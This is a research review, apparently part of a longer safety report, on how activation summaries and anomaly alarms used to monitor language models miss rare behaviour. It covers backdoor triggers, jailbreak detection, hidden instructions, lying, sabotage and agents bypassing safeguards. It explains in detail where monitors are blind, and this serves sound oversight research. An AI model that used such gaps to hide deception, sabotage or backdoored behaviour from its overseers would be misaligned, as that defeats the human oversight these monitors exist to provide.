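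The measure itself probably produces part of the trend. A classifier that ranked the X-rays at random would have an average precision of about 0.38 for "no finding", because 38 per cent of the test images belong to that class. For the class with the fewest test images, 55 out of 21,081, it would score about 0.003. Average precision can therefore fall by a much larger proportion for a rare class than for a common one. This could account for much of the pattern at 95 per cent pruning, where some networks were close to useless, but it is less likely to explain why average precision for rare classes began to fall under light pruning.

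Khalid and colleagues suggest that networks learn common diseases in several redundant ways, so they can still recognise these diseases after losing some weights, whereas recognising a rare disease depends on a few pathways. They didn't test this directly, but they did check whether pruning changed the heat maps that show doctors which part of an image led to a prediction. The amount of change depended on the pruning method and didn't consistently follow how common the disease was. The heat maps, the closest thing in the study to a summary of a model's internals, therefore didn't show the bias against rare classes that the predictions did.

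Damage from pruning is also easier to detect than an omission from a summary. If a pruned network can no longer recognise a hernia, anyone with labelled X-rays can count its mistakes. Omitting a feature from a summary leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so testing the model does not reveal the omission.

### Rare entries that survived pruning

One result seems to support the opposite view. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three small language models, trained SAEs on each model's activations before and after pruning, and found that rare dictionary entries survived much more often than common ones. An entry counted as surviving if it and an entry in the other dictionary were each other's closest match and their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7.

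The table gives some of the results. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers how active each weight's input is. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better.

| Model and pruning | Perplexity before and after | Survival, rarest fifth of entries | Survival, most common fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
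| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 30% | 17.7 → 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude, 50% | 17.7 → 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 64 → 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 50% | 64 → over 1 million | 22.5% | 0.1% |

These figures may not measure the effects of pruning. SAEs that started from different random weights matched on only about 2 to 4 per cent of their entries, even when the model was unpruned, whereas 50 to 80 per cent of entries matched between an original model and a lightly pruned one. Borobia and colleagues take this gap as a sign that they are measuring real effects of pruning. But they used one random seed as the reference for these comparisons, so the two SAEs probably started from the same weights.

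Because SAEs learn rare features slowly, a rare entry may stay near its starting direction and match its counterpart no matter what happened to the model. The table fits this explanation, since 77 per cent of Llama's rarest entries "survived" the removal of half its weights, even though the model could then hardly predict text. Comparing SAEs that started from different weights would show how much of the effect is real.

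Even if the effect is real, pruning could still harm rare diseases most, because the two studies measure different things. For example, a rare feature might depend on 2 weights and a common one on 20. If pruning removes 30 per cent of weights at random, the rare feature has a 49 per cent chance of keeping both weights, so its direction often stays unchanged, and a 9 per cent chance of losing both and disappearing. The common feature almost certainly loses some weights, which shifts its direction, but it keeps about 14 of the 20 and still works. A test that matches directions would therefore favour the rare feature, even though the common one would do better on a test of performance.

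A direction can also persist after a model has stopped using it. In the medical networks, removing 95 per cent of the weights by size left many activations well above zero, but those activations barely affected the predictions. Borobia and colleagues tested whether surviving entries mattered more to a model's output, by deleting entries one at a time, and found almost no difference. That test is hard to interpret because each deletion also replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and the reconstruction error probably affected the output much more than any single entry did.

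The study also covers only entries that an SAE has already learned, so it doesn't contradict Templeton and colleagues' finding that SAEs are less likely to learn entries for rarer concepts.

Borobia and colleagues also applied Google's released SAE for Gemma 3 to a version of the model with half its weights removed by Wanda. Pruning had raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text, yet the SAE's explained variance fell only from 0.989 to 0.976. That score would have given an overseer almost no sign of the damage.

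### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) studies the closest parallel to a monitoring summary. Researchers often explain a model by studying the few strongest directions in its internal vectors. To test whether such an explanation also covers unusual inputs, Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors, ran the model on the simplified versions, and checked whether it still made the same predictions.

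Their first model was a tiny transformer that had learned to close nested brackets of 20 types, as in "([]{})". To choose the right closing bracket, it had to find the most recent opening bracket that was still unclosed. Friedman and colleagues took the vectors that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to, and kept only their strongest directions in a sample of 1,000 training sequences, much as PCA would. With just four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

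The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost the finer distinctions the model needed for new arrangements. Anyone who checked the simplification on familiar data would have concluded that four dimensions explained the model.

A larger model trained to predict Java code had a milder version of the same problem. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time, keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions, and looked at cases the original model got right. Simplifying a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text had the biggest effect. When the next character belonged to a repeated word, this left 75 per cent of predictions unchanged on Java, but as few as 61 per cent on programming languages the model had never seen. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which a model can often guess from the nearby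 text. Deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference.

A simplified model can be more accurate than the original. In one version of the bracket model, Friedman and colleagues made each token attend only to its highest-scoring earlier token, a rule that wasn't fitted to any data. On brackets nested more deeply than in training, the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original. An overseer who relied on the simplified model would have expected the original to handle deep nesting better than it did.

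This setting still differs from monitoring. The models are very small, four dimensions is a much tighter limit than a few dozen SAE entries, and an overseer usually reads a summary without running the model on it. The unfamiliar inputs were also unlike anything in the data used to fit the simplification, which is only one way a behaviour can be rare.

Friedman and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the divergence. The data used to fit the simplification may have lacked the relevant cases, or the features that matter on unfamiliar inputs may account for little variance even when the data includes those cases. Their experiments don't settle which was responsible. The difference matters to an overseer because fitting the summary to more varied data would solve the first problem but might not solve the second.

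## Evidence from anomaly detection

Engineers who monitor factories and computer networks often fit a summary to normal data and then watch for cases that it reconstructs badly. A large residual, the part of a case that the summary fails to reconstruct, suggests that the case is unlike the normal data. An overseer could measure the residual for a language model in the same way. If the summary drops a rare feature, that feature ends up in the residual, so the overseer may notice that something is there even though the summary doesn't show it.

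### Two scores from one set of principal components

Monitoring with PCA usually relies on two scores. Let tᵢ be an activation's coordinate along the i-th principal direction, measured from the mean, and let λᵢ be the usual variance along that direction. If the summary keeps k directions, the scores are

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₖ²/λₖ

Q = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Hotelling's T² measures how far the activation lies from the mean within the directions the summary keeps. Dividing by λᵢ puts the distance in each direction in units of that direction's normal spread. Q is the squared length of the residual.

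Suppose normal data have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and the summary keeps only the first. If the data are Gaussian, a threshold of 6.63 on either score flags 1 per cent of normal cases. A case at (50, 0) has a T² of 25 and a Q of 0, so only T² flags it. The scores are reversed for a case at (0, 5), which only Q flags.

The Mahalanobis distance covers both cases by extending the T² sum to every direction, including those the summary drops. Its square is 25 for each case, above the matching threshold of 9.21. It even catches a case at (22, 2.2), which scores 4.84 on both T² and Q but 9.68 in total. *A Multi-Scale A Contrario method for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2021) computes the distance only within the first m components. For Gaussian data, the square of this distance follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, so a user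 can calculate the threshold from an acceptable false-alarm rate.

The rare feature from the theory section carries 20 per cent of the activation's squared length when it appears. Suppose PCA keeps 1,000 of 5,000 directions and explains 80 per cent of the variance, with the rest spread equally over the other 4,000. If the activations were Gaussian, Q would normally vary by only about 2 per cent of its average. The rare feature would double Q, so it would be easy to detect.

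A faint feature is much harder to catch. One that carried 0.1 per cent of the squared length would raise Q by half a per cent, well within the normal variation. It would stand out by about 4.5 standard deviations along its own direction, but Q sums over 4,000 directions, and the variation in the others masks it. In practice, strong features are also harder to catch, because real activations are not Gaussian. Some tokens always have larger errors than others, as Engels and colleagues found with SAEs.

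### Defects in the directions that vary least

In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) tested which directions matter most for finding defects in photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, such as pills and screws. They ran flawless examples through a network already trained to classify everyday pictures, took 272 numbers from one of its later layers, and scored new photographs by their Mahalanobis distance from the flawless ones. They then repeated the scoring with only some of the principal directions.

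| Directions kept | AUROC for defects |
|---|---|
| All 272 | 0.967 |
| Highest variance, holding 99% of the total | 0.934 |
| Highest variance, holding 95% of the total | 0.871 |
| Lowest variance, holding 1% of the total | 0.961 |
| Lowest variance, holding 0.1% of the total | 0.945 |
| Lowest variance, holding 0.01% of the total | 0.896 |

The last row uses only about 16 directions, which hold a ten-thousandth of the variance, yet it scores higher than the row using the directions that hold 95 per cent. A developer who used ordinary PCA to shrink the data before looking for defects would have thrown away the most useful part. Some of the gaps in the table are small compared with the standard errors (0.01 to 0.04), but dropping the last 1 per cent of the variance lowered the score at all nine network depths that Rippel and colleagues tested.

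A scratch on a pill probably shifts the network's numbers in many directions, not just the low-variance ones. A shift of 1 is only a tenth of a standard deviation in a direction where flawless pills have a standard deviation of 10, but it is ten standard deviations in a direction where they have one of 0.1. When Rippel and colleagues used plain distance from the mean, which doesn't scale shifts by standard deviation and so is dominated by the high-variance directions, the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.829.

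*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found a similar pattern in networks that classify small photographs. Unfamiliar images and images altered to fool the network varied more than normal ones along the low-variance directions, though those directions contributed little to the classification. An alarm based on them may therefore detect an unusual input without showing that the unusual part affects what the model does. Low-variance information does sometimes affect behaviour, as in Lampinen and colleagues' small networks, which relied on a low-variance property.

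Low-variance directions also produce more false alarms. In a test with a smaller network, Rippel and colleagues set a threshold that should have flagged 0.3 per cent of flawless images. It flagged 5.8 per cent when they kept the directions holding 99 per cent of the variance, 13.5 per cent when they kept all directions, and 18.9 per cent when they kept only those holding the last 1 per cent. The score divides by each direction's variance, so a small error in estimating a tiny variance has a large effect. Language model developers can collect far more activations than Rippel and colleagues had photographs, but they must also estimate thousands of directions.

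### Anomalies that leave almost no residual

An autoencoder that has seen only normal data can still reconstruct anomalies well. Bhattad, Rock and Forsyth (2018), in *Detecting Anomalous Faces with 'No Peeking' Autoencoders*, point out that an autoencoder trained on faces may learn a way of compressing images that also works for cats, because its training doesn't discourage it from reproducing them. They call this peeking, because the autoencoder copies part of the strange image instead of replacing it with something typical.

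To prevent it, they covered one square of the photograph at a time, had the autoencoder fill in the gap from the rest of the face, and measured the difference from the original, called the residual. They trained the autoencoder on people without glasses and treated people with glasses as anomalies. When the eyes are covered, the autoencoder fills in bare ones, which leaves a large residual if the person is wearing glasses. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.925 when computed from these residuals, but 0.508, about the same as guessing, when computed from the autoencoder's compressed codes. They don't give a score for residuals computed without the covering, only example images in which those residuals are a poor guide.

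The same experiment included a network trained to recognise faces. A classifier trained on labelled examples used this network's features to detect whether someone was wearing glasses, and was 99.4 per cent accurate. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same features without labels, scored 0.528. So a general anomaly detector can almost entirely miss a property that a trained classifier detects almost perfectly.

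Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that under PCA every point in the space spanned by the kept directions has a residual of exactly zero, however far it is from the normal data. They extend the proof to linear autoencoders, which learn the same space, and show by experiment that nonlinear autoencoders can behave similarly.

In one experiment, researchers trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched its two-dimensional code for points with suspiciously low reconstruction error. One such point, far from the training data, produced an image that resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a real digit was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits.

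T² would probably catch the image far from the training data. It would be less likely to catch the blend, which lies between two groups of normal images and may be close to the overall mean.

Bouman and Heskes searched for these worst cases and generated the images with the autoencoder's own decoder, which makes low errors more likely. Whether the problem appeared also depended on the choice of digits, the random seed and even the number of passes through the training data. They consider this dangerous in itself, because someone without examples of the anomalies cannot tell whether a particular autoencoder has the problem.

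An SAE can rebuild any combination of its entries, including combinations that never occurred in its training data. If broad entries rebuilt the activation in the logging-tool conversation, the residual would be normal and the strength of each entry might be too, in which case only the combination would be unusual. To catch this, an overseer has to score the entries themselves. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does this for image classifiers. Its method compares an image's entries with the average entries for the class the classifier predicted, and raises an alarm when the similarity, averaged over several layers, is too low.

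### Alarms on language models

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combined an SAE's residual with its entries in a single score for language models:

score = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared residual on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of entry i, and pᵢ is how often that entry was active in training. The score gives extra weight to rare entries, but only those the SAE has learned. At equal strength, an entry that was active on 1 token in 100,000 adds about five times as much as one active on 1 in 10.

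They tested it on a small model trained only on children's stories without spelling mistakes, which made typos easy to detect. When they put typos in 80 per cent of the words, a threshold two standard deviations above the normal average caught 99.8 per cent of the altered texts and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the clean ones.

Jailbreaks were harder to detect. Suresh and colleagues tested 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, and 4,571 worked. An alarm based only on the number of active SAE entries distinguished the successful prompts from the failed ones 67.8 per cent of the time. All the prompts were jailbreak attempts, so the test doesn't show how well the alarm would separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests.

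Suresh and colleagues also compared their score with the Mahalanobis distance. The correlation between the two was 0.66 when 80 per cent of the words had typos, but −0.07 when only 20 per cent did. Many of the lightly altered texts had scores in the normal range, so the low correlation may just mean that both scores were mostly noise, rather than that they would help an overseer catch different anomalies.

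In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison on six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. They fitted several alarms to about 206,000 activations from harmless exchanges, then tested them on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks. The table gives ranges for the five larger models.

| Method | AUROC | Share caught with 5% false alarms |
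|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.84–0.91 | 41–64% |
| SAE residual, adjusted for groups of similar texts | 0.90–0.92 | 45–72% |
| Distance between SAE entries and the nearest group's average | 0.86–0.94 | 26–68% |
| Probe trained on harmful examples | 0.97–0.99 | 91–96% |

The alarms found much of the harmful material without any examples of it, but they missed far more of it than the probe did. The simple Mahalanobis distance did nearly as well as the methods that needed an SAE.

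The method that measures distance between SAE entries uses only the entries most often active on harmless text. This restriction raised the AUROC by 0.12 on one model and 0.09 on another, and made little difference on the rest. For the kinds of harm tested, the rarer entries seem to have added mostly noise, which is evidence against the idea that rare entries are the most important to monitor. But harmful requests are common in online text, and a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations might activate only the entries that this method leaves out.

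### Reading changes in the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, argue that methods based on activations need examples of the anomaly, which overseers of rare behaviour don't have. They cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations. When the share of positive examples fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the F1 score of SAEs dropped from 0.702 to 0.239 and that of PCA from 0.695 to 0.038. Much of the drop occurs because F1 falls as positives become rarer, even if the detector stays the same. A detector that always answered "yes" would score 0.667 on the balanced data and 0.02 on the unbalanced data, so PCA barely beat it on either.

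Their own experiment is more informative. They studied a model with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. They took 626 prompts without the trigger, added 313 harmful prompts with it, and ran PCA on the activations. The first two components separated the prompts with the trigger from the rest, but not when they added only 10 such prompts. The formula from the theory section, p(1 − p)a², predicts this, since using 10 examples instead of 313 cuts the variance due to the trigger by a factor of about 14. The trigger may still have been visible in a later component. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) likewise found that anomalous texts overlapped with normal ones in a plot of two principal components.

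Zhong and Raghunathan's alternative, WeightWatch, subtracts the model's weights before fine-tuning from those after it and finds the directions in which the difference can change the activations most. It keeps 20 directions from each of two weight matrices per layer, or 1,280 for a model with 32 layers. As the model processes ordinary conversations, WeightWatch records the highest and lowest similarity between the model's activations and each direction. If a conversation falls outside the recorded range for any direction, WeightWatch raises an alarm and then widens the range to include it.

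After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has at most a 1 in n chance of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. If any new high or low in t directions raises an alarm, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions and a million conversations, that limit is 0.26 per cent.

This works even if the trigger never appears in the monitoring data, because fine-tuning has already changed the weights. A rare trigger is easier to detect. In eight of nine backdoor set-ups, WeightWatch flagged at least 93 per cent of the conversations with a trigger, with false alarms on under 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged only 67 per cent, apparently because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the range. WeightWatch did much better when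 Zhong and Raghunathan chose different trigger words.

On five of the backdoored models, the researchers compared WeightWatch with an alarm based on how much fine-tuning had changed the size of the activations. WeightWatch caught at least 98.7 per cent of the triggers on every model, while the other alarm caught between 11.5 and 97.4 per cent, depending on the model. The researchers also used WeightWatch to try to detect questions about topics that developers had trained models to forget. It flagged 91 per cent of the conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95 per cent of those about harmful content in another, but only 36 per cent of those about hazardous biology and hacking in a third.

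WeightWatch is itself a compressed summary, because it keeps only the largest changes to the weights. It could therefore leave out a behaviour that fine-tuning taught through a small change, much as PCA leaves out a feature with little variance. There are signs of this in OLMo, whose training data are public. Political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent of the fine-tuning examples, but when a language model labelled the directions, none of the labels mentioned politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the examples may not have changed the model's behaviour, but they didn't test this.

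The method also needs a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared. When applied to the final weights alone, it detected every trigger in some models but did little better than chance in others.

### Unusual and dangerous inputs

All of these alarms measure how unusual something is, but an overseer wants to know whether it is dangerous. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey that covers self-driving cars and similar systems, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. They recommend judging a monitor by whether it catches the model's mistakes rather than unfamiliar data.

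Harmless text can look more alarming than harmful text. Suresh and colleagues' model of children's stories gave Shakespeare an average anomaly score of 600, compared with 569 for stories with typos in half the words and 528 for clean stories. Chen and colleagues tested one of their alarms on two kinds of harmless text that they had not used to fit it. At a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of familiar harmless text, it flagged between 12 and 92 per cent of the unfamiliar text, depending on the model. When they included this text among the harmless examples, the AUROC fell below 0.5 on three of the six models. On those three, a randomly chosen harmless exchange looked more unusual than a randomly chosen harmful one more often than not.

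Chen and colleagues largely fixed this with labels. Harmful texts and unfamiliar harmless texts tended to fall into different groups, so the researchers adjusted the scores within each group using 1 per cent of each kind of text. The AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model, and the alarm flagged at most 4.1 per cent of the unfamiliar harmless text. But 1 per cent of the harmful texts was about 3,000 examples, far more than anyone would have of a rare behaviour. With about ten examples of each kind, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89. The adjustment also used the same two kinds of harmless text as the test, so a third kind might cause false alarms again.

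The alarm can also miss bad behaviour, and this mistake is harder to notice. If a model flatters its users in a tenth of its conversations, the data used to fit the alarm will include many examples of flattery, so the alarm will treat it as normal. The alarm could also miss a rare lie whose activations closely resemble those of common honest statements, because neither T² nor Q would be high.

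## How a monitoring pipeline can allow for what summaries drop

If neither a summary nor an alarm on its residual reveals a rare lie, a developer can train the summary differently, read more of it, or check it against the raw activations. Some of these measures are supported only by arithmetic. Researchers have tested others, though mostly on behaviours far more common than one in a million conversations.

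### Training the summary on more relevant text

A summary gives little weight to a feature that seldom occurs in its training text, so one remedy is to change that text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, do this to train "specialised SAEs". They start with a general SAE and a few examples of a topic, search a large corpus for similar text, and continue training the SAE on what they find.

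Researchers used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from a general collection of web pages for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when the SAEs were tested on physics questions in a format unlike the papers. Training repeatedly on the original examples helped on similar papers but worsened results on the questions. A developer with a few examples of sabotage should therefore use them mainly to find related text for training.

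Muhamed and colleagues measured coverage of rare concepts by listing the ten output tokens that each SAE entry promotes most strongly and checking which words from physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered many more of the rare words than an SAE given extra training on unselected web pages. This shows that the dictionary contains directions related to those words, but not that the matching entries are active whenever the concept comes up.

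Their best-known result is a gain of 12.5 percentage points on a classification task. They used a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. To stop it relying on gender, they switched off the SAE entries that carried gender information. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups (men and women in each profession) was then 76.0 per cent with a general SAE and 88.5 per cent with one specialised on text like the biographies. After they retrained the classifier, the gap shrank to half a point (89.0 against 89.5).

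Gender is not a rare concept, so this is weak evidence about rare ones. In a second, more relevant version of the experiment, Muhamed and colleagues cut the general SAE to an eighth of its size, so that it lacked many of the entries it needed. Accuracy on the worst group fell to 48.6 per cent. Specialised training raised it to 78.8 per cent, and this time most of the gain remained after retraining. Five example biographies had been enough to retrieve the text for the specialised training.

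The rare feature in the theory section shows why this should work. It appears on 1 token in 100,000, where it accounts for 20 per cent of the activation's squared length. If the retrieved text contains it on 1 token in 1,000, its share of the variance rises from two millionths to two ten-thousandths, which would be enough for even PCA to keep it in that section's example. But retrieval can only find text that exists, and a corpus may contain many stories about sabotage but no case of this particular model sabotaging anything. Those stories may produce different activations from sabotage by the model itself.

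O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, go further and train SAEs on one domain from the start. They used 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, and compared the results with Google's general Gemma Scope dictionaries. At the same number of active entries, the medical SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 per cent more variance, and they had entries for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. A linear map could also predict less of their residual from the activation, which by the reasoning of Engels and colleagues means that they missed fewer features.

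O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. Their measurements can't show this, because they are again shares of variance, which a disease mentioned once in 50 million tokens would hardly affect. The experiment is better evidence about behaviour that is absent from the summary's training data. An overseer who monitors coding agents should train the summary on transcripts from coding agents. Smith and colleagues' result also supports this, since further training on chat data closed about half the gap between their SAEs and a probe. But a medical SAE has few entries left for anything else, so an overseer would need to keep a general summary as well, or run one for each domain.

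### Giving badly reconstructed tokens more weight

A developer can also keep the text and change how the errors are averaged. Muhamed and colleagues replace the ordinary average with a tilted loss:

tilted loss = (1/t) · log[ (1/N) Σ exp(t·Lᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of activations in a training batch, Lᵢ is the SAE's loss on activation i, and t sets the tilt. The formula approaches the ordinary average loss as t approaches 0, and the largest single loss in the batch as t grows.

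Suppose a batch has 1,000 activations. The SAE misses 20 per cent of the squared length on 999 of them and 40 per cent on the one with the rare feature. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the losses are 0.2 and 0.4. Under the ordinary average, the rare case has a weight of 0.1 per cent in the next update. Under the tilted loss its weight is

exp(0.4t) / [exp(0.4t) + 999·exp(0.2t)]

which is 0.7 per cent when t is 10 and 96 per cent when t is 50.

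Muhamed and colleagues first tried an extreme tilt, with t set to a billion, on a tiny model trained on children's stories and an SAE with only 64 entries. The errors on rare tokens became smaller and less variable, while the average error rose slightly. On physics text, combining the tilted loss with retrieval covered more rare words than retrieval alone, and the advantage grew with the tilt. A language model given the labels of the resulting entries could also predict more accurately when those entries would activate.

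The labels did well partly because the entries became broader. Muhamed and colleagues say the tilted loss finds more concepts but gives less precise control over each, and they recommend it for detection. Broader entries are both useful and risky for an overseer, since a summary can hide sabotage in an entry that also covers ordinary debugging.

The loss also acts only within a batch. If a batch contains 4,096 tokens, a feature that is active on 1 token in 100,000 will be absent from 96 per cent of batches. In those batches, the extra weight goes to whatever else the SAE reconstructs badly, which may be garbled text or an odd file format. The method helps only with rare features that leave a large residual, not with faint ones. It needs no description of the rare behaviour, but it lowers average accuracy, takes more computing time and sometimes makes training unstable.

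### Weights, penalties and learning speed

Other reweighting schemes may not help rare features, because they are designed to correct something else. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes weighting each dimension of the reconstruction error separately, with smaller weights for dimensions that mix more concepts, to reduce interference between overlapping features. Its theory assumes that all features are equally common, so it makes no prediction about rare ones. A rare feature that lies mostly in heavily mixed dimensions would get less weight than before.

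Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead adjust the sparsity penalty for each entry to reduce the number of dead entries. On Llama 3.1 8B, with about 126 active entries per token, 39 per cent of their dictionary's entries were dead, compared with 80 per cent for TopK. Explained variance was also lower, at 0.469 compared with 0.656 for TopK. TopK's share of dead entries is probably higher than it need be, because the comparison left out the usual techniques for reviving them.

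More live entries need not mean more entries for rare features. The penalty on entry i is multiplied by

wᵢ = √(reference activity / average activity of entry i)

where the reference is the mean activity of the busiest 5 per cent of entries and wᵢ can't exceed 10. An entry with a hundredth of the reference activity therefore pays the full tenfold penalty, and an entry for a rare feature would be in this group. Chaudhry and colleagues at one point describe the effect the other way round, as a heavier penalty on very active entries, but that isn't what the formula does. They didn't measure how well the method recovers rare features.

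Chen et al.'s algorithm divides the entries into groups and adjusts each entry's threshold until the entry is active at the rate assigned to its group. A developer can reserve some entries for features that occur on, say, 1 token in 10,000 without knowing what those features are, but has to get the range of frequencies about right. In a synthetic test with 128 features that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, the algorithm recovered all the features when its assigned rates covered the true frequencies, and 3.9 per cent when they didn't.

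The strongest results for rare features come from Vafaii and colleagues' method, which learns rare features as fast as common ones. They tested it on SynthSAEBench with as many entries as true features. The table gives the F1 score for detecting the rarest quarter of the features. The improved versions include techniques for keeping entries in use. For JumpReLU and Matryoshka, for example, the training procedure periodically redirects unused entries towards what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

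| Design | Standard version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.82 | – |
| Vafaii and colleagues | 0.95 | – |

When they divided the features into fifths by frequency, their method recovered more directions and detected features more accurately than the JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs in every fifth. In this test, then, it did better on rare features without doing worse on common ones. The method needs more computation because it works out each activation's entries over many steps instead of one. The improved versions are also encouraging because they show that much of the usual loss comes from training choices a developer can easily change, although Vafaii and colleagues ran each version only once.

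Even the rarest features in this data appear on about 1 activation in 2,000, so each occurs some 100,000 times in 200 million training samples. On Gemma-2-2B, Vafaii and colleagues trained on only 50 million tokens. They improved the detection of ordinary concepts, with single-entry probes right 78.9 per cent of the time, against 77.4 per cent for the best rival they trained on the same amount of data. But a behaviour that occupies 1 token in 100 million would have only a 39 per cent chance of appearing even once in 50 million tokens, and faster learning can't help if the behaviour isn't in the training data.

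### Reading enough tokens

Even a perfect summary is useless on a token that nobody reads. Suppose 20 tokens of a 4,000-token transcript carry a sign of misbehaviour, and an overseer reads the descriptions of 50 tokens chosen at random. The chance of including at least one of the 20 is

1 − (1 − 20/4,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

If the descriptions of only half of those tokens mention the misbehaviour, the chance drops to about 12 per cent. This is a realistic worry, because NLA descriptions in the blackmail evaluation left out suspicions the model was writing down at the time.

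If the overseer read about 560 random tokens, the chance of hitting at least one of the 20 would rise to 95 per cent. If the 20 are consecutive, an overseer who reads every twentieth token, 200 in all, is certain to hit one. Spacing the sample evenly takes no more reading than choosing the same number of tokens at random, and is never much worse unless the signal recurs at regular intervals.

Torrielli and colleagues tried to do better by predicting which tokens were worth describing. They generated 4.7 million NLA descriptions, covering every token in four collections of transcripts, and had a language model judge whether each one mentioned the relevant threat. They then tested 13 signals that take little compute, such as how surprising the token was, where the model attended, and how large the activation was.

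A simpler method, a logistic regression that Torrielli and colleagues trained on the layout of the chat alone, usually beat all the others. Its inputs included who was speaking, how far into the transcript the token came, and whether the token belonged to the markers between messages. The table shows the success rate from reading 5 per cent of tokens as a share of the rate from reading them all, where success means finding at least one relevant description.

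| Transcripts | Chosen by chat layout | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document | 99.5% | 76.1% |
| Attempts to hijack a model that guards an access code | 100% | 100% |
| Models hiding a secret word | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| Models lying | 81.3% | not given |

The last row comes closest to what an overseer of rare behaviour needs, and it has the weakest result. Requiring three relevant descriptions instead of one also lowered the secret-word figure to 56.8 per cent, which matters because Anthropic's researchers trust an NLA's claim more when it recurs.

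These transcripts were short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5 per cent meant reading roughly 4 to 13 tokens. The layout method works because each collection puts its threat in a predictable part of the conversation. The position is much harder to predict when an agent decides to bypass a safeguard somewhere in a run of 100,000 tokens. The method also needs labelled examples of the threat, and so do the 13 signals, because their meaning changes from one threat to the next. The model's next-token predictions tend to be confident in a hidden instruction, which is fluent text, and uncertain at the point where it is withholding a word. An overseer who guessed the wrong direction for a signal would do worse than by picking tokens at random.

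The most extreme token was also often a poor choice. In seven of the ten combinations of model and data set where relevant descriptions were scarce, the best single signal's top-ranked token never had a relevant description. It was often the first token of the transcript, which has an abnormal activation regardless of the text. Token selection is therefore a promising way to detect behaviour that is rare within an input, provided the overseer can already describe the behaviour and knows roughly where to expect it.

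### Probes that read every token

A probe takes so little compute that it can run on everything, but combining thousands of token scores into one verdict is difficult. If 20 of 4,000 tokens score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05, which is below any sensible threshold.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, mostly using short prompts, then tested the probes on attack requests placed before, after or inside large collections of code. The false alarms in the table are for harmless coding requests that came with similar collections, averaging over 900,000 tokens.

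| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of the highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

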